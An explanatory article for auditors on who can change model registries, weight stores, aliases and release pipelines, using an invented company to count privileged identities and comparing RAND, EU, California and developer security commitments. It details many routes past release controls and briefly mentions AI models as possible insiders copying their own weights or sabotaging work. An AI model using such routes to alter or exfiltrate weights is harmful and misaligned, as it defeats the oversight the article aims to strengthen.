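# Access to Model Registries and Weight Storage: Provisioning, Privileged Accounts and What an Auditor Can Rely On

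## What is a model registry, and why does an auditor care who can change it?

A model registry is a system in which an AI developer records the versions of its trained models, the status of each version and who approved it. A team may train many versions of one model in a year, and colleagues use the registry to look up which one customers are using and where it came from. A company can also set up its software to release a version to users only if the registry holds the required approvals.

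An internal or external auditor would like to accept those approvals without investigating each one. Whether that is safe depends on who can change the approvals, the model's files, the rule, or the version that users get.

### The parts of the system

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that a program adjusts during training until the model does its task well. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the word for "all learnable parameters derived by training the model on massive datasets". Weights are stored in ordinary files, often very large ones. Anyone who replaces these files replaces the model, but its name and version number can stay the same.

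The registry usually does not hold those files. In MLflow, an open-source tool for managing models, the registry entry and the weights are stored separately. MLflow's *Backend Stores* describes a database for identifiers, tags and metrics, while its *Artifact Stores* covers the weight store, where the weights are kept, such as Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. A company that has secured its registry therefore still needs to secure its weight store.

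Each entry has a version number and can carry tags. MLflow's *Model Registry* gives the example of a tag marking a version's validation status as "approved". It also describes aliases, which are movable names. A team can point the alias "champion" at version 1 and set its production software to load "champion". If someone later points the alias at version 2, users get version 2, even though no file has changed and nobody has registered anything new.

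The last part is the serving system, which loads the weights onto computers and answers users' requests. Databricks, which sells a data and machine learning platform, treats serving and the registry as distinct components, although its serving product relies heavily on the registry to track versions. Because the two are separate, an approval rule in the registry restricts the serving system only if somebody has connected them.

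### One version, from training to users

Ostrey is an invented company that serves as a running example. It has one registry, one weight store and one release pipeline, which is the program that carries an approved version from the weight store to the serving system. Ostrey makes 24 releases a year. Two of its nine employee approvers must sign each release, so a year's releases need 48 signatures, and any of 36 possible pairs can sign a given release. On paper, only the nine approvers and the pipeline's own account can affect a release, which makes ten identities (accounts under which a person or a program acts).

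When a training run finishes, it writes its weights to the weight store. The training software then registers a new version as pending, with a pointer to the files and a note of the run that produced them. Colleagues test the version and attach their results, and two approvers read the results and sign. Once the pipeline finds both signatures, it fetches the files and passes them to the serving system, and from then on users' questions go to the new version. Promoting a version means changing its status, label or default setting so that it can reach users.

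Commercial products follow much the same path. *Model Registration Deployment with Model Registry*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a training pipeline that adds a new version to the registry at the end of each run. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, with Amazon's project templates, changing a version's status from pending or rejected to approved starts an automated deployment. Changing it from approved to rejected also starts one, which deploys the latest version that still has approval. A person can therefore move users back to an older model just by withdrawing an approval.

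AWS also notes that a customer can write code to set the status from an evaluation score. An "approved" entry in such a registry may therefore mean that a program compared two numbers and no person looked at the model. According to AWS's *Update deployment information (Studio)*, approval leads to deployment if someone has set up a rule connecting the two events. Even with that rule, someone with the right permissions might be able to deploy an unapproved model another way.

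### The approval rule and what it assumes

Under Ostrey's rule, the serving system may load a model version only if the registry holds signed approvals of that version from at least two different approvers. This is a registry-enforced release approval.

The condition concerns a record. Ostrey cares about something else, namely whether two approvers judged these particular weights fit for release and whether users are now getting those weights. The record supports that conclusion only on four assumptions about access:

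- Only an approver can create an approval, and only in their own name. If one person can act under two approvers' accounts, or can write straight into the registry's database, the count may reach two with a single approver involved, or none.
- The weight files stay as they were when the approvers signed. If someone can overwrite them afterwards, the signatures belong to a model that is no longer there.
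- Nobody can quietly alter the rule. That includes the number two, the list of nine names, and the pipeline code that does the counting.
- No other route leads to users, such as copying files directly onto the serving machines.

No real company can meet these assumptions literally, because every one of these systems needs an administrator. The workable version is that only a few people and programs can break an assumption, and that the company knows which ones they are and controls what they do.

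The rule also depends on the approvers' judgement, which access controls cannot enforce. Two approvers who sign without reading the test results still satisfy |A(v)| ≥ 2. An auditor has to examine the quality of their judgement separately, for instance by asking what they had in front of them when they signed.

### Copying weights and changing them

Much of the writing on the security of weights concerns theft, which is a loss of confidentiality. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* explores how a developer could protect weights from a range of attackers, and RAND (2026) has since extended that framework. In a report on models whose developers publish the weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explains that anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own or rented computers, which limits what others can do to monitor its use.

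Release approvals depend on integrity, which fails when someone changes the weights or releases a version without the required approval. Suppose an Ostrey engineer with read access to the weight store copies a model to a private computer. The damage could be severe, but every release that year still had two genuine approvals, and users still got the weights that the approvers had signed for. If an engineer can instead overwrite files in the store, the approvals may be worthless even if no model is ever copied, because nobody can tell from the registry alone whether the files are still the ones the approvers assessed.

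A company's list of people "with access to the weights" may be the wrong list for an auditor checking release approvals. It may include people who can only read the files and leave out people who can change what users get by moving an alias, even though they can't open a weight file. An administrator of the weight store can typically both read and overwrite the files, so someone who steals that administrator's password could copy the weights or tamper with them.

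### Why an auditor tests the rule a few times and then relies on it

The method comes from audits of financial statements, where automated checks have been common for decades. A standard example is the three-way match, in which accounting software processes a purchase only if the order, the shipping document and the supplier's invoice agree. If a clerk made this comparison, an auditor would have to look at many cases spread over the year, because the clerk's care could vary. In *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks*, Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) accepts that an auditor may not need to extend the testing of an automated control, since the control should work consistently unless someone changes the application. The board counts the application's tables, files and other permanent data as part of the application. At Ostrey, the list of nine approvers and the required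 number of signatures are data of this kind.

The test can be short. KPMG's handbook *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025) suggests asking the system's owner how the control works, inspecting its configuration or code, watching the system block a payment when the match fails, and repeating a calculation independently. An auditor at Ostrey could read the pipeline's settings and then watch it handle a version signed once, a version signed twice by the same approver, and a version signed by two approvers. The pipeline should refuse the first two and release the third.

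Those trials show how the rule behaved on the day of the test. For the rest of the year, the auditor depends on IT general controls, which cover access, changes and operations and keep automated rules working as designed. If these controls are sound, the auditor can rely on the approval rule, which means accepting its result without checking every case it handled.

The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, lets the auditor extend this from one year to the next. Under *AS 2201*, its standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting, an auditor who has tested an automated control may conclude in a later year that it still works, without repeating the specific tests. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective and continue to be tested, and the auditor must verify that the control itself has not changed. The PCAOB adds that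 a control may depend on data outside the program, as an automated interest calculation depends on a table of rates. It regards the approach as especially effective for purchased software whose vendor does not give customers access to the source code. The approach is much less suited to a release pipeline that a company's own engineers rewrite every few weeks.

Small changes can defeat the whole arrangement. Insight Magazine, an accountancy publication, describes a three-way match that applies to invoices above $50. Someone temporarily raises the threshold to $50,000. The software still follows its settings, but large invoices now pass without a match. The equivalent at Ostrey would be to lower the required signatures from two to one for an afternoon, release a version, and restore the setting before anyone looks.

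A weakness elsewhere in the system can also undermine a control. The AUASB staff publication *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) describes an auditor who has tested a three-way match and the protections against unauthorised changes to it, and found no problems with either. The auditor then learns that nothing prevents unauthorised access to the database of usernames and passwords for the people who may change the match. The auditor may therefore be unable to rely on the earlier results, although a review of the system's logs might show whether anyone altered the control.

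For this reason auditors look beneath the application. KPMG divides an IT system into four layers (application, database, operating system and network) and looks for risks in each one that matters to the control. Its list of common access risks includes permissions that exceed a person's job, permissions that outlast the need for them, and privileged access (rights to change or override a control) held by unsuitable people. One of its examples is the "root" account on a UNIX computer, which can edit a company's file of suppliers directly, bypassing the accounting application's security. A registry running on a similar computer could have the same problem. The registry application may block a third person from approving a release, while an operating system administrator can still add the approval to the database.

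An auditor could check all 24 releases by hand, but the list of releases and the signatures both come from the registry. A version that someone loaded straight into the serving system would not be on that list. The AUASB says that when a company conducts its business through IT and keeps no record of transactions outside the IT system, checking the transactions alone may not yield enough evidence, and the auditor then has to test the controls.

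Failures of this sort are common in ordinary companies. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) cites a review of disclosures from 2004 to 2022 by the research firm Ideagen Audit Analytics, which found that IT problems had become, for the first time, the issue auditors cited most often in adverse opinions on internal control. KPMG lists weak control over system administrators as a recurring cause. These figures cover only financial reporting, so they are weak evidence about model registries, but the same kinds of control appear to apply. According to BDO's IT audit guide *Artificial Intelligence*, AI does not require new kinds of general control, though the existing ones may have to extend to the model, its data pipelines, the software that coordinates its work, and AI agents.

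Ostrey's count of ten identities comes from its release policy, which names those with a part in the release process. The policy leaves out the people who administer the registry's database, manage the storage account that holds the weights, or can log in to the machines that serve the model, unless they are also approvers.

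## Which permissions amount to the power to release a model?

Ostrey's policy is based on job descriptions, which gives a count of ten identities. A more reliable method is to list the actions that could put an unapproved model in front of users, then find every account that can take one of them. Few of the permissions involved have "release" in their names, and most look like rights to edit a label, write a file or manage a group.

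### Changing an approval

If the pipeline acts on a version's approval status, anyone who can set that status can release the version or, at Ostrey, supply one of the two signatures needed to release it. The registry will usually record the change because it is made there.

The permissions that let someone release a model differ widely between vendors. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists the permission needed for each request to its server. Anyone who may update a model can add versions to it, tag them, set aliases and move versions between stages. If a company marks approval with an MLflow tag, everyone who can register a version can therefore also approve it. Since version 3.17, according to MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, an administrator can grant rights over versions separately from rights over the model. However, such a grant covers the versions of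 every model the holder can read and can't be limited to one model.

Databricks offers deployment jobs, which are workflows that test, approve and deploy each new version of a model. In the approval step, which Databricks' *MLflow 3 deployment jobs* labels experimental, the job checks for a tag with the value "Approved". A user can add the tag by clicking the Approve button or by typing it in. An approver needs one permission to tag the model (APPLY TAG) and another to manage the job's runs. A company can stop a model's owner from approving alone by making the tag "governed", so that only chosen people may assign it. If someone deletes the governed tag, anyone with APPLY TAG can set the value again, as Microsoft's *Create and manage governed tags* explains.

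In Amazon's SageMaker, permission to update a model version covers more than its approval status. AWS's *UpdateModelPackage* describes a single request that can include both a new approval status and the storage address of the weights. Someone with unrestricted permission to make that request might approve version 7 and point its entry at different files in the same step. Administrators can restrict the permission with conditions. In an example from AWS's *Staging Construct for your Model Lifecycle*, an administrator prevents a data scientist from moving a model from "Development" to "Production".

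The conditions need to cover registration too. AWS lets an administrator restrict version creation by approval status, which suggests that without such a condition a person could register a version that is already approved. In SageMaker, the approval status and the status of a lifecycle stage can both be "Approved". AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* lists "Approved" among the ready-made values for the stage status. An auditor has to find out which of the two statuses the pipeline reads.

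### Changing the rule

Someone who can switch off the approval rule doesn't need an approval, and in some products the rule is off until an administrator turns it on.

Oracle's *Model Governance* describes software with separate requesters, reviewers and approvers. By default, however, users can approve models they submitted themselves, because the setting IS_SELF_USER_AUTH_ALLOWED is "Y" for compatibility with earlier versions. Changing it to "N" and restarting the application blocks self-approval. The setting is stored in a configuration table, so anyone who can edit that table and restart the application can turn self-approval back on.

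DataRobot's platform for building and running models doesn't require approval before deployment unless an administrator creates a policy, according to the company's *Governance*. Administrators can later pause or delete the policy, according to DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies*. A policy can also include an automatic action for requests that nobody reviews, such as cancelling the replacement of a model after seven days. Deleting the policy triggers that action for all requests still awaiting review, so an auditor should find out which action the policy specifies.

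Even an active policy may restrict less than it seems to. In DataRobot's *Model deployment approval workflow*, the account that creates a deployment can't approve it, but one person may have two accounts. A deployment flagged "NEEDS APPROVAL" can also make predictions before anyone approves it, and DataRobot only recommends contacting an administrator before using it. Ostrey's pipeline, by contrast, would refuse to load an unapproved version.

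In Databricks, a model's owner can disconnect the deployment job from the model by clearing one field. At Ostrey, the equivalent would be a change to the pipeline's code or its list of approvers. The registry might not record that change, because the code is in another system with its own history.

### Overwriting the weights

If an engineer replaces a version's files directly in the weight store after the approvers have signed, the registry has no record of the change. Any evidence would be in the weight store's own logs. Comparing the files with a digest recorded at approval would also reveal the swap, because a digest is a short value computed from a file's contents and changes if they change. A replacement made after the release takes effect only if the serving system loads the files again, for example when it restarts or adds machines.

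Permission to write files is usually kept in a different list from permission to approve. Databricks stores a model version's files in a default location specified by its catalog (a large container) or schema (a smaller container inside the catalog). Databricks' *Unity Catalog privileges reference* describes a separate privilege, WRITE FILES, for writing directly to a cloud storage path that the company has connected to the platform. An auditor should check whether any such path overlaps with the location where the models are stored. The company's cloud administrators may also be able to write there without appearing in any Databricks list.

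A SageMaker entry can record an ETag, a value that Amazon's storage service assigns to a particular file's contents. A pipeline that compares the recorded ETag with the stored file's ETag before loading the weights could detect a replacement. However, an update to the entry can also change the recorded ETag, so the comparison is much less useful if the same people can overwrite the files and update the entry.

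### Changing which version users get

This is probably the easiest right to overlook, because moving an alias looks like housekeeping.

Weights & Biases (W&B) sells tools for tracking machine learning work. According to its *Reference an artifact version with aliases*, anyone with the Member or Admin role in a registry can move an ordinary alias, but only an Admin can add or remove a protected one. If a company's production software loads whichever version has the alias "production", every Member can change what users get until an Admin protects that alias. W&B automatically moves another alias, "latest", to the newest version linked to the collection, and according to *Configure registry access*, every Member can link one. If production software loads "latest", any Member can therefore release a model by linking it.

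Snowflake, a data platform, designates one version of each model as the default, which production code can call. Of the three privileges on a model, either USAGE or READ allows a role to run it, and READ also gives access to the files, but only OWNERSHIP allows a role to choose the default version. A model must always have a default, so the first version becomes the default as soon as someone logs it. For companies that aren't ready to go live, Snowflake suggests logging a first version that only produces an error.

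Snowflake recommends this arrangement where the model's owner has the authority to choose the production version. For other companies, it describes two alternatives: a tag controlled by a separate production role, or a separate production schema into which another role copies the chosen versions. The second strongly separates development from production, but in Snowflake's sample set-up, the role that copies versions receives all the rights of both the model's owner and the production role. One person with the copying role could therefore alter a development model and then promote it.

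In Databricks, only the model's owner or an administrator of the metastore (the top-level container) can set an alias. According to Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, scheduled jobs use the version the alias points to the next time they run. The requirements for moving the alias don't include an approval tag, so an owner could apparently point it at an unapproved version.

In W&B, however, the owner of a registry gets no extra permissions and may be someone who can only view it. A list of owners is therefore nearly worthless as evidence for W&B, though it is important evidence for Snowflake or Databricks. In Red Hat's registry software, everyone with access to a registry can register, edit, deploy and delete the models in it.

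A person may also be able to bypass the alias. According to Microsoft, loading or deploying a model in Azure Databricks requires only the EXECUTE privilege on the model and access to its catalog and schema. Someone who also has rights on the serving system might deploy an unapproved version, though users would get it only if their requests went to that deployment.

The registry shows where an alias points now, but it can show where the alias pointed in the past only if the product keeps that history. If someone moves an alias for an hour and then moves it back, the current settings will look normal.

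### Granting rights and acting as someone else

People who can't release a model today may be able to give themselves the right. In Databricks, the MANAGE privilege doesn't include every other privilege on a model, but its holder can grant themselves the rest. Databricks' *Manage Unity Catalog object ownership* adds that a holder of MANAGE can transfer a model to themselves or to a group they belong to. The new owner can move the alias, so an auditor who checks only who can move it now will miss anyone who could gain that right through MANAGE.

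Some people get these rights without anyone deciding to give them. Whoever creates a model in MLflow automatically receives MANAGE on it and can grant access to others. In W&B, an organisation's administrators are Admins of its registries by default. MLflow also creates an administrator account with a password published in its manual, and recommends changing the password as soon as possible. Until someone does, anyone who can reach the server can use that password to act as an administrator.

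A temporary grant can be hard to spot afterwards. A registry administrator could make a friend an approver, wait for the signature and then remove the friend from the list. The model's entry would show a signature from someone who was an approver at the time, and the current list would show nothing unusual. An auditor would need a history of permission changes to see what happened.

Acting as a service account, an identity used by a program, has a similar effect. A Databricks deployment job starts automatically with the credentials of the model's owner. Databricks warns that anyone who can create a version can therefore run arbitrary code as part of the job, and recommends running the job under a service identity with minimal permissions. Without that precaution, a junior engineer who is only allowed to create versions could submit one containing code that moves the alias, and the record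 might attribute the change to the owner.

Service accounts can also have more access than anyone intended. W&B automatically gives them the Member role in any registry visible to the whole organisation, so they can move its ordinary aliases. In a restricted registry, they get that role automatically only if one of their teams has at least Member access. An Admin who changes a registry's visibility may not realise that this also changes what dozens of service accounts can do. Red Hat's registry lets an administrator give access to all the service accounts in a project at once.

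### Altering the logs

Someone who can alter logs can hide the use of any other permission, even though altering logs doesn't itself release a model. Several products keep a useful history. AWS's covers approvals and stage changes, and DataRobot's shows who made and reviewed each change to a deployment. An auditor can rely on such a history only if the people whose actions it records can't edit it or turn it off.

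It also matters whether an action passes through the application that writes the log. MLflow stores its users and permissions in an SQL database, which by default is a file in the directory where the server starts. A person who can write to that file could add a permission, use it and then delete it. Only the use would pass through MLflow, so a log written by MLflow would not show that the permission had been added or deleted.

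### Working out effective access

Effective access is everything an identity can do, including through groups, inherited roles and the right to act as another identity. It is often wider than the role listed next to a person's name.

W&B gives a person the highest of three roles: the registry's default for the organisation (unless the registry is restricted), their own role, and the registry role of any team they belong to. A Viewer whose team is an Admin of the registry is therefore effectively an Admin, whatever their position within the team. Another page of W&B's instructions gives examples in which that position does matter, so an auditor should check the effective role shown in the registry's membership list. Service accounts don't inherit a higher role from their team. DataRobot uses a simpler method, giving each user all the permissions set for them and for their groups.

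Databricks passes privileges down from a catalog to its schemas and from a schema to its models, including models that don't exist yet. Someone with ALL PRIVILEGES on a schema can therefore tag every model in it and add versions. A search for people with APPLY TAG may miss them, because Databricks lists their access only as "ALL PRIVILEGES". When Databricks introduces a new privilege, existing holders of ALL PRIVILEGES generally get it automatically, so an access list that was acceptable two years ago may now allow more than its reviewer agreed to. A few privileges, including MANAGE, always need a separate grant.

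In MLflow, a platform administrator can do anything. A workspace is a separate area of the server, and its manager can do anything within that workspace, even where another rule denies access. For everyone else, MLflow takes the highest permission from the person's roles, but an explicit denial overrides it. If the person can read a model, a grant on its versions overrides a grant on the model itself, even if the grant on the versions is lower.

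Finally, MLflow applies the server's default permission, normally READ, as a minimum. If an administrator of a server without separate workspaces raises it to EDIT, every user can edit every model unless a denial applies. The change would not appear in any user's list of roles.

These calculations stop at the edge of each product. MLflow can't take into account that one of its read-only users administers the storage account. A company that wants the whole picture has to do the rest itself, starting with one identity:

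1. List the rights granted directly to it in the registry, the weight store, the pipeline and the serving system.
2. Add what it gets from groups, from containers such as schemas, and from default settings, and then apply any denials.
3. Add the rights of every other identity it can act as, including any program whose password or key it can read.
4. Add every right that it could grant itself.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the enlarged list until nothing new appears.

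An identity belongs in the count if its final list contains any of the rights described above, except the right to alter logs. Log rights also matter to the auditor, but they don't allow anyone to release a model to users.

### From ten identities to 31

Ostrey works through these steps for all its accounts, counting each identity once, and finds 31 that could affect a release.

| Identities | Number | How they could affect what users get |
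|---|---:|---|
| Approvers | 9 | Sign a version, with one other approver |
| Pipeline account | 1 | Pass any files to the serving system |
| Registry administrators | 6 | Add approvers, or write approvals into the database |
| Engineers with write access to the weight store | 8 | Replace files after the approvers have signed |
| Other service accounts | 4 | Change registry entries or weight files |
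| Break-glass accounts, for emergencies | 2 | Override the normal restrictions |
| Cloud administrator | 1 | Grant themselves any of these rights, or log in to the serving machines |
| **Total** | **31** | |

The nine approvers face the closest scrutiny under the policy, and they are also the only ones bound by the approval rule. An approver who wants to release a bad model needs a second approver to sign. Each of the other 22 identities could change what users get without anyone else's agreement. Only one of those 22, the pipeline account, appears in the policy.

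The total doesn't measure risk very well. An engineer who replaces files has to do it at the right moment, and the new files have to work on the serving system, but neither constraint applies to the cloud administrator. The 31 identities also don't necessarily represent 31 people, since one person may use several accounts and several people may know the password to one. The count is still useful because the auditor can use it to identify whose access to examine, and a test based on the policy would have missed 21 of these identities.

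### Rights to keep apart

Segregation of duties means splitting rights so that no one can both prepare a release and approve it. It also applies to other pairs of rights that become dangerous when one person holds both.

| Rights to keep apart | What someone with both could do | One way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Registering a version and approving it | Release their own work without review | Turn off self-approval in Oracle; use a governed tag in Databricks |
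| Approving versions and writing to the weight store | Get a harmless model through review, then replace its files | Block changes to a version's files once it is registered |
| Approving versions and choosing the approvers | Add a second account and supply both signatures | Give the list of approvers to someone who can't sign |
| Changing the pipeline's code and starting a release | Lower the required number of signatures, release, then restore it | Require a second engineer to accept every code change |
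| Writing weight files and updating the recorded digest or ETag | Make replaced files pass the check | Let only a separate account record the value |
| Altering a development model and promoting it | Change a model just before it goes to users | In Snowflake, give the promoting role READ on the development model instead of ownership |
| Any right that can affect a release and altering logs | Release a model and remove the evidence | Copy logs to an account that these people can't change |

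The company has to apply this table to each person's effective access, because the two permissions in a pair often come from different sources. A person might be named as an approver and also have write access to the weight store through a group they joined for an old project. Someone who reviewed the approver list and the group's member list separately would see nothing wrong with either.

Ostrey's own rule has a gap in the first row. It requires two different approvers but lets the person who trained the model be one of them. An approver who registers a version can also sign it, so only one other person has to look at it. Ostrey could close the gap by having the pipeline ignore a signature from whoever registered the version.

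A team of four can't easily assign a different person to every row, and a model that sorts internal support tickets may not justify the effort of separating these permissions. In such cases, it can be reasonable to let the owner choose the production version, as Snowflake's simplest arrangement does. But the registry then records the owner's decision, which an auditor shouldn't treat as an independent approval.

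Even a large company can't separate every duty. Ostrey's cloud administrator can regain any right that somebody takes away, because the job includes granting rights. But Ostrey can copy the logs to an account the administrator doesn't control and ask someone else to read them.

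## What do laws, standards and AI developers say about who may reach the weights?

An auditor would want an outside standard to judge whether thirty-one identities is too many for Ostrey. Researchers, regulators and AI developers have all written rules on access to weights. Most of them were worried about theft, so their rules are stricter about copying weights than about replacing them or choosing which version users get.

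### RAND's five security levels

Much of this work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the one before and includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND developed the levels with help from 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules on access |
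|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access; nobody shares an account; a log shows which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers; employees log in with hardware security keys; nobody can edit the log |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Numerical limits on access; no permanent access; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
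| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Changes to the code that gives access to the weights wait, for example, 24 hours; hardware prevents edits to the log |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone; nobody can recover a lost key |

RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, but RAND's measures don't address them until SL3. At that level, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them. No outside service has access. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, such as one for a new data centre.

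Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND presents its levels as a rough guide, not a standard, so a company with 25 people who can copy its weights hasn't broken any rule.

These limits do little to help an auditor check release approvals, because RAND considered only theft, copying and mimicry. Ostrey has eight engineers with write access, well below the smallest of the three limits, but any of them could replace an approved model.

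The SL3 rule on code is more useful. It requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the check. RAND's definition of sensitive material includes code and configuration files that affect the system's security. If Ostrey treated its pipeline this way, no engineer acting alone could lower the number of required signatures from two to one. The rule might not cover aliases, since an alias is usually a database entry rather than code or a configuration file.

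SL3 also calls for frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a secure master copy. RAND notes that a company could extend this method to protect the integrity of the wider system. Checking stored weights against a digest recorded at approval follows the same idea.

RAND's researchers have since applied the framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes compartmentalisation the central principle, meaning that people learn only what their work requires. A company would have to apply this carefully to release approvers, who need to know a good deal about a model to judge it.

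### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the details and sets out measures to protect "unreleased model parameters". These appear to include the weights of models that customers already use, because the security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

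The main provisions on access are:

- The developer must prevent unnecessary access by "explicitly authorising only required software and persons". It must enforce this with multi-factor authentication and check it at least every six months.
- It must limit the number of people who can reach the weights through an interface without special protections. The Code gives no figure.
- It must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to the weights or to the systems that manage such access.
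- It must keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where it stores weights. This is an inventory of copies and need not record approvals.

The six-monthly check in the first provision could mean reviewing the whole list of authorised people and programs, or confirming that authentication still works. At Ostrey, about 12 releases would go out between checks.

The rule on background checks is the closest to an auditor's concerns because it covers write access and the people who administer access. At Ostrey it would apply to the eight engineers and the cloud administrator, but it might not apply to registry administrators who have no access to the weight files. A background check may keep an unsuitable person from being hired, but it doesn't limit what anyone can do once hired.

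Samwald and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, because a model might copy its own weights to another computer or sabotage the developer's work. The measures listed against this are isolating models from other systems and checking training data for signs of tampering. Neither would stop a model with access to the registry's database from adding an approval.

The Code names "unauthorised releases" among the risks that security should reduce. Another commitment allows a developer to put a model on the market only after judging the systemic risks acceptable. But none of the listed security measures requires a technical control that keeps a model out of the serving system until the developer has made that decision. A developer could carry out all of them and still let a single engineer move the alias that its production software loads.

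Developers don't have to sign the Code and can demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the choice to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

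The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, include requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling them. A developer that skips the six-monthly check hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it may now have to show the Commission how else it protects its weights.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

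The wording suits release approvals better than RAND's limits do, because overwriting a file in the weight store is a modification even if nothing leaves the company. It doesn't cover someone who points an alias at a different model version without changing any weights. As enacted, the law also doesn't limit how many people may have access, or specify how they must authenticate or how often access must be reviewed, so an auditor has little to test if the developer's published description is vague.

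An auditor may have to look beyond a company's best-known safety document for the statement they need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, leaves SB 53's requirements to separate compliance frameworks.

### What Anthropic promises

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists non-binding plans from October 2024 to end permanent, high-level access to weights. An employee who needed access would confirm their identity with a hardware device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary and carry as few permissions as possible.

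As of its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic required a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. People using privileged cloud identities had to authenticate again every hour. The report gives no maximum number of people with access, and Anthropic redacted some details about the second approval for public safety reasons.

The second approval makes it harder for one person to get in, but it may not restrict what that person does next. Suppose an Ostrey engineer gets permission to repair a damaged file in the weight store. If the permission covers the whole folder, the engineer could also overwrite an approved model, even though the second employee approved only the repair. Hourly authentication limits how long a thief can use a stolen login, but a dishonest employee can log in again.

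The report also excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 aims to protect against. ASL-3 is Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards for models that could give meaningful help with the threats it considers most serious. Sophisticated insiders are defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so a new graduate who is allowed to request an hour's access would count.

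At Ostrey, this class would include the eight engineers and the cloud administrator, who are among the people an auditor most needs to ask about. They would still face controls such as the second approval, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its ASL-3 protections would stop them.

This exclusion has grown. Anthropic says that before May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Its stated reason, given in February 2026, was that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than the company had yet made.

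An earlier version of the policy gave another reason for excluding certain attackers, including state-sponsored programmes. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post, quotes the policy as expecting tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. This may be a reasonable argument about theft, since a thief gains little from a model that isn't much help. But it doesn't apply to tampering, because an employee with no use for a stolen model can still damage the model customers rely on.

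The post also argues that the term "insider" was not meant to include the staff of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, even if they have persistent access to machines that process Anthropic's weights. If so, the exclusion for insiders wouldn't apply to them. Any company that rents its computers faces the same question about its provider's staff. Ostrey's 31 identities include its own cloud administrator but nobody employed by the cloud provider, whereas RAND's SL3 would deny access to every outside service.

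Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 makes recommendations for the whole industry that apply once AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe. The argument should consider "unauthorized modification of models", and restrictions should apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic also suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

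But Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to gather logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. This could reveal that a weight file had been replaced, but it wouldn't prevent the replacement. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all usage on sensitive computing clusters.

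### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind bases its commitments on RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do, but sets no limit of its own on how many people may reach the weights. RAND's limits and two-person rule would in principle apply to a model at SL3 or above, as would RAND's focus on theft.

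In a June 2024 account of its research computers, OpenAI said that access to the storage for research weights required approval from more than one person. Like Anthropic's rule, this controls who gets in. The account is more than two years old and covers research systems, so an auditor shouldn't treat it as evidence of how OpenAI releases models today.

### When the weights stay the same

A rule about weights can also miss changes that matter a great deal to users. The August commentary notes that two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests or answers, and Mythos 5 is available by invitation only. If someone switched off Fable 5's extra classifiers, the public would get something much closer to Mythos 5, but a digest of the weights would still match.

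An incident in 2026 involved a similar gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which ran for about two weeks without classifiers to block dangerous biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

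Strict limits on access to the weight store would not have prevented this, because the contractors never needed the files. If Ostrey's approvers sign off on a model together with particular safety filters, an auditor also has to count the people who can change those filters, so Ostrey's total of 31 may be too low.

### What is not public

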